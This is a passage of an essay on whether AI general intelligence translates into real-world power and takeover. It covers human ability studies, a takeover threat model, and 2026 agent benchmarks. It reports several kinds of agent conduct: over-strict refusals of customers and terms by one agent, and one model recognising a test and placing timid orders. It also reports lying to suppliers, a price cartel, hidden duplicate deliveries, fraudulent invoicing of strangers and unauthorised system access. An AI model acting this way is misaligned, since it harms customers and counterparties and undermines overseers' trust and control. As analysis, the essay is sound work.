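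An AI also would not need to be omnipotent to take control, since no human government is. It would need only an advantage over the people and machines that oppose it. The listed limits rule out a superintelligence that can do anything immediately. Those in the middle of the table matter most, because they would give opponents time to notice and respond.

### Separating capability from power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that greater intelligence will put AI in control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can and should control. According to a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have muddled thinking about advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor replace these concepts with capability and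 power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment.

Technology has made people far more powerful without any comparable change in their brains. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI rather than with unaided people. They see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people who use it, and they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

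Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, because organisations have to change before they can use it well. Factories gained little from electric generators for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. To benefit, owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Learning is also slow where mistakes could do serious harm. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but the same cycle of practice and improvement took self-driving cars over two decades, because safety limited how fast engineers could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on knowledge that requires experiments on people or organisations, because societies won't let anyone run such experiments freely.

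The history of electricity is good evidence about how quickly people hand power to a technology, but weaker evidence about an AI that acts without permission. An AI that ran its own company wouldn't have to overcome an older company's habits, although it would still need customers, suppliers and a bank. AI could also reach a strong position through slow adoption, if organisations gave it more responsibility each year and grew dependent on it.

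How a capable agent compares with people who use AI depends on whether those people can trust their systems and act on the advice in time. If they can, every advance in AI helps them too. But a hostile AI might be a copy of the system that advises its opponents, and people who have to approve each step might respond too late.

### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman make the same comparison but add a reason to expect people to remain competitive with AI. They accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform people in many fields. They then distinguish short-term tasks, whose results people can judge as soon as the work is done, from long-term strategies, which nobody can judge until they have been carried out. A company's board can't test a ten-year strategy in advance the way an engineer can test a bridge design.

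Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive supported by AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. They expect the AI engineers to be very useful in both, but they don't expect the AI chief executive to have much of an advantage, because beyond a certain point a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. The world is too unpredictable for the kind of plan that wins at chess, where a player might sacrifice a queen for a gain many moves later.

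In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Amodei agrees that even an extremely powerful AI could predict such a system only slightly further ahead than people can.

However, an agent can win without looking far ahead. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning each of many separate, short contests against its opponents. It would have about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests, and over a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. An AI that reacted faster and made slightly better decisions could therefore gradually pull ahead.

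The longer a campaign runs, the harder it is to keep secret. If each step carried a 1% chance of exposure, an AI would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps undetected, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000. So a small advantage adds up over a long campaign if the AI can survive its failures, but a long campaign is very risky if one failure would end it.

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI has to find only one long-range strategy that beats people, while they would have to rule out every such strategy. That is a fair objection to their title, but they claim only that the evidence is against a decisive advantage. Another commenter said that scientists sometimes follow a programme for decades, whereas many companies plan only for the next quarter. If so, an AI that is good at research might be better at long-term work than Barak and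 Edelman's division suggests.

Part of their case is also out of date. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and they said that reinforcement learning (training by reward) had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Their argument about unpredictability doesn't depend on the training method, so it still applies.

### Cognitive ability and success among people

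If intelligence reliably brought power, the most intelligent people would tend to be rich or in charge. Several large studies have examined this. Nordic military records are especially useful because they cover much of the male population.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish conscripts to their later wages. Men with higher wages generally had higher scores, but above €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which roughly one man in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. A summary from the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck and social background probably explain much of the difference in pay at the top.

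*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found no plateau in scores among high earners, using records of over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, and the gap in scores between neighbouring income groups was greatest near the top. An earlier note on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), reported that 29% of the top 1% scored in the highest of the army's nine bands, which is designed to hold about 4% of men. Terviö could not explain the difference from Sweden. It may arise because the countries divide income between work and capital differently, which would affect high earners most.

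The steeper slope doesn't show that each extra point of ability is worth more than the last. Suppose ability and earnings both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4. People at the 90th percentile of earnings would then average 0.51 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and people at the 99th would average 0.93. Ability rises almost as much over those nine percentiles as over the 40 between the median and the 90th, simply because percentiles are further apart near the top of a bell curve.

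The Swedish plateau doesn't show that extra ability is useless either, because it describes the average ability of people with a given income, while the takeover argument depends on the average success of people with a given ability. *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review, describes two other analyses of Swedish conscripts that suggest a fairly stable link between ability and earnings across the range. One grouped men by test score and found that earnings rose most steeply with score among the lowest scorers and at similar rates for everyone else.

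Earnings are only a rough indication of power, since a well-paid surgeon may command nobody outside the operating theatre. Research on leadership provides more direct evidence. *Intelligence and leadership*, a meta-analysis by Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the limited range of people in the samples. Even at the higher figure, differences in intelligence account for only about 7% of the variation in leadership.

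Very high intelligence may even cause problems for a manager. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, gave IQ tests to 379 business leaders in 30 countries and had an average of eight co-workers rate each one. According to Scientific American, the ratings peaked at an IQ of around 120 and then declined. The ratings reflected co-workers' opinions, not what the leaders achieved. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge results more than relationships.

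Barak and Edelman use another set of Swedish conscription data to compare occupations:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

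They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. The table could not show an average that high, because the army's scale stops at a score of 9, about two standard deviations above the mean. But the leaders' averages are well below that limit, and doctors score higher than the chief executives, who earn three times as much. Intelligence is evidently one of several things that help people become leaders, but it is not the decisive one.

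### How far the human evidence extends

These studies compare people who all have one body, think at similar speeds and live for about as long. They show that a modest advantage in test scores brings a modest advantage in pay or leadership. Nobody in the data has an advantage many times larger, so the studies can't show what effect one would have. Extrapolating from Swedish conscripts to a superintelligence would therefore be unreliable.

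The comparison with other species goes beyond the range of human intelligence, but it gives only one clear case of a species that came to dominate the rest. It also can't separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of language, hands and accumulated knowledge.

The studies are even less informative about copying and speed, because no person has ever run a million copies of themselves or done a year's thinking in a week. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Asia Times, treats intelligence as having an upper limit, so that further gains eventually become marginal. But he also expects machines to have many other advantages, such as faster processing. If he is right, the weak link between test scores and leadership is poor evidence about the features of AI that would matter most.

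An army or a large company may be a better comparison for those features than a gifted individual. Organisations can do far more than their cleverest member, and some have taken over countries. But those that did started with people, equipment and money, and usually with some legal authority or popular support. Their history is much stronger evidence that coordinated numbers bring power than that intelligence alone does.

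### Premises that would close the gap

The takeover premise is much more plausible if it specifies an AI's circumstances as well as its skills. It needs at least four additions, although plenty of one can partly make up for a lack of another.

The AI needs **access** to such things as computers, money, communications, and people or machines that will carry out its instructions. Discussions of AI often assume this access without saying so. Amodei defines powerful AI as having internet access and being able to order materials and direct people. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's interfaces with the world and the laws governing it will matter greatly, but leave both outside their forecasts.

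The agent also needs **time** to gain power. Thinking faster saves time only on the parts of a plan that consist of thinking. Many of Amodei's limits hold in the short run but loosen over years as an AI builds better tools. An AI that people would shut down within a week therefore has far fewer options than one they trust for a decade, because its plan has to work within that week.

**Weak opposition** means that people and their own AI systems fail to stop the agent. Barak and Edelman hope that AI with short-term goals could help people write software that is mathematically proven secure, which would block many attacks by humans and machines. They also think engineers may be able to extract useful components from an AI with long-term goals and use them without those goals. Opponents don't have to find the best strategy themselves, because checking a solution is often easier than finding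 one. But these defences work only if people build them before they need them, and if rival companies and governments cooperate well enough to use them.

Finally, the AI needs a **motive** to seek power. Bostrom argues that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term goal, so an AI wouldn't have to value power for its own sake. The question is then whether AI systems will have long-term goals. Barak and Edelman argue that such goals are hard to train. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a long task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, it will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts and rarely learn anything from the rest.

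Barak and Edelman also argue that training on short tasks gives a system no reason to develop a long-term goal unless the goal helps with those tasks. Their example is an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a test and later starts writing its own tests. It could fail one task on purpose by writing a faulty test that would make all its later tasks easy. They don't expect it to do this, because its training rewarded each task separately and never rewarded sacrificing one task for later ones. But they concede in a footnote that, for subtle reasons, such training could still produce long-term goals by accident.

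## What do current AI systems show about general ability and real-world capability?

No one has computed Υ for a current AI model. Tests of current models measure general ability more loosely, as success on a wide range of problems that people chose, so they are only indirect evidence about Υ. If the models that scored highest on these tests were also the best at planning, persuading and gaining resources, it would be more likely that some broad score predicts real-world capability, but still unclear whether a simplicity-weighted score does.

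### A simulated year in business

Running a business requires long plans, and a bad decision in the first month can still cost money in the last. Andon Labs, a research group that studies AI agents in business, tests this in *Vending-Bench 2*, where a language model manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email and sets prices. It also has to deal with suppliers who cheat or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

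In September 2026 the best model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which finished with an average of $15,515. The top models use their tools as steadily at the end of the year as at the start, and they get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. By a rough estimate, a good strategy would make about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. A straight line through the record scores rises by $822 a month, and at that rate the record would take almost five years to reach $63,000.

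Newer models don't always earn more. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 of the earlier Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422.

Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, came 12th, possibly partly because it recognized the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings, the model recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price, a basic level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. This was partly right, since the test's public description mentions both supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints. The model also negotiated weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.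 The suspicion and the small orders may be unrelated, but if one caused the other, the score understates what the model could do in a business it treated as real.

The same family of models did far better in another simulation. *AI老板500天模拟经营* (金融界, 2026) describes Princeton University's CEO-Bench, which puts a model in charge of a start-up for 500 days with $1 million in cash. The model acts once a week and has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, developing the product and selling to companies. It has to use sales, cancellations, complaints and social media to infer what each of the 26 customer groups will pay and how much they care about quality. Most models failed to keep their initial $1 million, but Claude Fable 5 finished its better run with $47.1 million.

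Fable 5 led one test while its successors did poorly in the other, which is odd because both reward planning under uncertainty. The difference may be due to the change in versions or to chance, since two runs are very few. But the vending machine test also depends heavily on haggling by email, and a model could be good at strategy and bad at haggling. A single ability to run a business doesn't seem to explain both results.

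In one respect these simulations are closer to the environments in Υ than to a real shop. If a formula sets how sales respond to price, an agent can learn the formula, much as it could learn how the man with the $10 notes responds to "yes" and "no". Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried a real shop in *Project Vend* (2025), where an AI shopkeeper called Claudius sold goods in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

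In the second phase, as The Decoder reports, Anthropic replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, opened shops in New York and London, and made a profit. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the new model was introduced together with revised instructions, more tools and additional roles, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the result. Customers could still manipulate the AI, and it still made legal mistakes. The original shop was also in its owner's office, so Claudius never had to find customers, which many new businesses fail to do.

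### Forecasting

Planning depends on forecasting, and the models' forecasts have improved quickly. The platform Metaculus asks AI bots and professional forecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same future events, such as a company filing to go public by a certain date. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one and those of ten professionals into another, then scores the two teams against each other. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each contest, where zero means that the teams did equally well.

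| Contest | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. For the spring contest, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could have been somewhat better. Individual professionals did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

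Some of the bots' skill came from the software built around the models. Metaculus entered 65 simple bots, each running a different model or setup with much the same prompt. In every earlier contest that Metaculus lists, a Metaculus bot had reached the top ten, but none did in spring 2026. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research in parallel and combines repeated forecasts, according to its maker. After surveying 39 developers about an earlier contest, Metaculus concluded that such choices make a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models. This advantage may not last. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

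Bots are also close to the top in other forecasting contests. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. *ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up.

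Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, disputes this last finding. It objects in *Not So Fast* that a system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market overreacts to news. It adds that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its own work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost vanished by spring 2026.

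On some questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current price in a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants would have done better by copying that price, and that none did reliably better than it. The superforecasters' median forecast came close but didn't beat the price either. A tie between AI and people on these questions is therefore weak evidence that their judgement is equally good, because both could get much of their score from the market price.

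Even excellent forecasts of this kind cover only part of planning. Most contest questions ask what will happen, but a planner has to know what would happen if it took different actions. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, as something researchers still have to test. A model that forecasts elections well might still be unable to predict which advertisement will sell its product.

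### Persuasion

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, models shifted people's political opinions in a few minutes of conversation, and special training and prompting mattered more than model size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes these experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The study appeared in *Science*, according to the University of Oxford (2025).

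Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's immediate effect remained.

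To separate the influences, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
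| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

To select replies, the researchers trained a second model on over 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it scored as most persuasive. This selection raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

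Two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining, yet in a direct comparison the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much to get the same gain from size alone. The newer GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be considerably larger.

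When Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models the same training in conversation, with nothing aimed at persuasion, size still had an effect. Each tenfold increase in computing power made the models 1.8 points more persuasive. They found no reliable effect of size in the commercial models, whose training differed. General ability can therefore make a model more persuasive even if nobody intends it, but other differences between models can easily hide this effect.

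The persuasive models relied more on information than on psychological technique. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. PsyPost reports that a second international team ran a similar study, and that the two studies together covered four countries.

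Moving a stated opinion by ten points is much easier than getting someone to hand over money or a password. The participants were paid to take part, risked nothing in the conversation, and had no particular reason to distrust the chatbot's motives. In Vending-Bench 2, a supplier who is persuaded gives up money, although the suppliers are simulated. Claude Opus 5.5, which was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. This kind of lying isn't necessary for success, however, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

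Skill at persuading others also doesn't protect a model from being persuaded. The employees who bought tungsten cubes from Claudius used ordinary conversation to persuade it to act in their favor.

### Money and access

The simulated profits haven't carried over to real markets. In December 2026, Andon Labs, the research group behind the vending machine, published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three leading models each started five real businesses. All 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website, email and a way of taking payments. The agents could create other agents to help them, but they weren't allowed to contact strangers to make sales, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

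| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by profit, although it sold nothing. It spent little on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service and turned away customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. An agent that did nothing would have ranked higher, so this trial measures caution as much as business skill.

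Claude Fable 5.2 did find something that people would buy, mostly energy-code reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals. Its losses and revenue imply that it spent about $1,710, so it took in about 41 cents for each dollar. Faisal reports that it turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with around 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to break even if the extra sales had cost nothing to fulfil.

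Two other real trials produced no revenue. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a small iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had its own computer, $350, and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and the agent had $250.50 left. It wrote useful code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

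In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. The models sent 2,797 unwanted emails. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Several models were idle most of the time, one for over 40 hours straight. Running all seven cost about $3,200, mostly in model usage fees.

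The lack of revenue is weaker evidence of the agents' inability to run a business than it seems. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, so nobody had much chance to pay them. None of these trials included people working under the same conditions, and few people could build a profitable business from nothing in three days. A year-long trial might go much better, as the simulated ones do, or the agents might lose more money.

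All three trials gave the agents accounts, money and tools, so a lack of basic access doesn't explain the results. But the agents lacked a reputation, existing customers and a cheap way of reaching new ones, which can take a business years to build. The simulations and the office shop largely provided these.

An agent could also gain money or other resources dishonestly. AI companies have disclosed cases in which agents got into computer systems that nobody had authorised them to use. An agent that tries this gets immediate feedback when it succeeds, and it doesn't need anyone to like its product. The access could be worth far more than the profits of a vending machine. But the agent may not keep it, because the owner can shut the agent out after noticing the intrusion.

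In the vending machine simulation, agents also gained resources improperly. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games where it competed with other models. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times but always rejected it. How much an agent gains therefore depends on both its abilities and what it is willing to do.

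### Do the abilities rise together?

General ability and real-world performance have mostly risen together over the past two years. The record score on the vending machine test has climbed steadily, forecasting bots have almost caught up with professional forecasters, and the office shop has gone from a loss to a profit. Growing general ability could explain all of this, but so could separate improvements made at the same time, since developers train each new model on more kinds of task and give it better tools.

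Results are much less even between mathematics and practical work. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Within two weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 was losing an average of $203 on each of its small businesses.

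This comparison is not quite fair, because the mathematician guided the proof and a different model may have run the shops. But other practical tests show the same unevenness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, although two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

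Programming for a particular company can also be hard for AI systems. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from companies' private code, such as fixing billing or calculating taxes. Eight set-ups each attempted every task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's programming tool, succeeded in 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%). With only ten tasks, one unusually hard or easy task could change this figure a good deal.

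Barak and Edelman distinguish tasks that people can judge at once from strategies that they can judge only later, and this distinction explains part of the pattern. A mathematician or a computer can reject a faulty proof right away, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. A shopkeeper may need months to discover that a supplier is unreliable. But the distinction doesn't explain the programming results, since a company can test code quickly. The difficulty there seems to lie in a company's own rules and habits, which no public text describes.

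Rankings of current models also differ from test to test. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of Epoch's index, but one sold 11 products in the real trial and the other none. On the 2026 C-test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had fairly similar scores, yet Claude Opus 5 earned twice as much as Claude Fable 5.1 from the vending machine. Among leading models, a general score does little to predict which one will make more money. It may still distinguish leading models from much weaker ones, as Grok's rise from $35 with version 4.3 to $10,537 with version 4.7 suggests.

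A profile of separate abilities may be a better guide than any total score. Hernández-Orallo and others rated test questions on 18 general scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge a question requires, and worked out how far each of 15 language models could get on each scale. Comparing a model's profile with the demands of a new question predicted fairly well whether the model would answer it correctly, even for unfamiliar kinds of task. Abilities therefore seem to carry over between tasks in an orderly way. But these were test questions with known answers, so the same profiles may not predict which models would win a negotiation or run a profitable shop. Unlike Υ, which adds results together into one score, this approach reports each ability separately.

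### A delay, or separate training?

This evidence could mean that general ability does carry over to the real world, but with a delay. The best example is forecasting, where bots lost badly to professionals in mid-2025 but were almost level with them within a year. General models seem to reach the specialised systems' level about six months later. On this view, the AI-run businesses that failed in 2026 are like the bots' poor forecasts in 2025, and better models will soon run businesses profitably.

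The other reading is that each capability depends on its own training, tools and access. Persuasion is the best example. A small model with the right training was as persuasive as a much larger one, and the gap between two versions of the same model was larger than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The winning forecasting bots also relied on software people had designed for the task. If this reading is right, an AI with higher general scores still won't be a good negotiator or shopkeeper until somebody trains it for the job and gives it the means to act.

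To tell the readings apart, a test should change only the general model and keep the special training and tools fixed. The experiment with identically trained open models comes closest to this, and it supports the first reading, since larger models persuaded people better without any training in persuasion. But even a thousandfold increase in computing power would add only about 5.5 points. Metaculus's simple bots, which share much the same prompt, give a more mixed result. GPT-5.1 did best in spring 2026, but the older model o3 scored about as well as GPT-5.2, and the uncertainty around all these scores is large.

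Vending-Bench 2 also gives every model the same task and tools. The rising record supports the first reading, while the drop from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 shows that a newer model can do worse at something its developer wasn't directly trying to improve. Both readings seem partly right. General ability raises a model's starting level, and training, tools and temperament determine much of what it achieves from there. The delay was short for forecasting, where a model needs little beyond news and past data, but it could be much longer for a business that has to win customers' trust.

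The result most relevant to Υ comes from Epoch AI, which had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to see whether they improved with practice. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored somewhat higher than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a year before, but only because they started at a higher level. Epoch AI found no sign that the newer models learned any better while playing. This is only one game, and better notes or more practice might change the result. An agent scores well on Υ by learning what an unfamiliar environment requires, while many of the tests on which models have improved measure what they learned beforehand. Models' general scores and usefulness could therefore rise for years while their Υ hardly changed.
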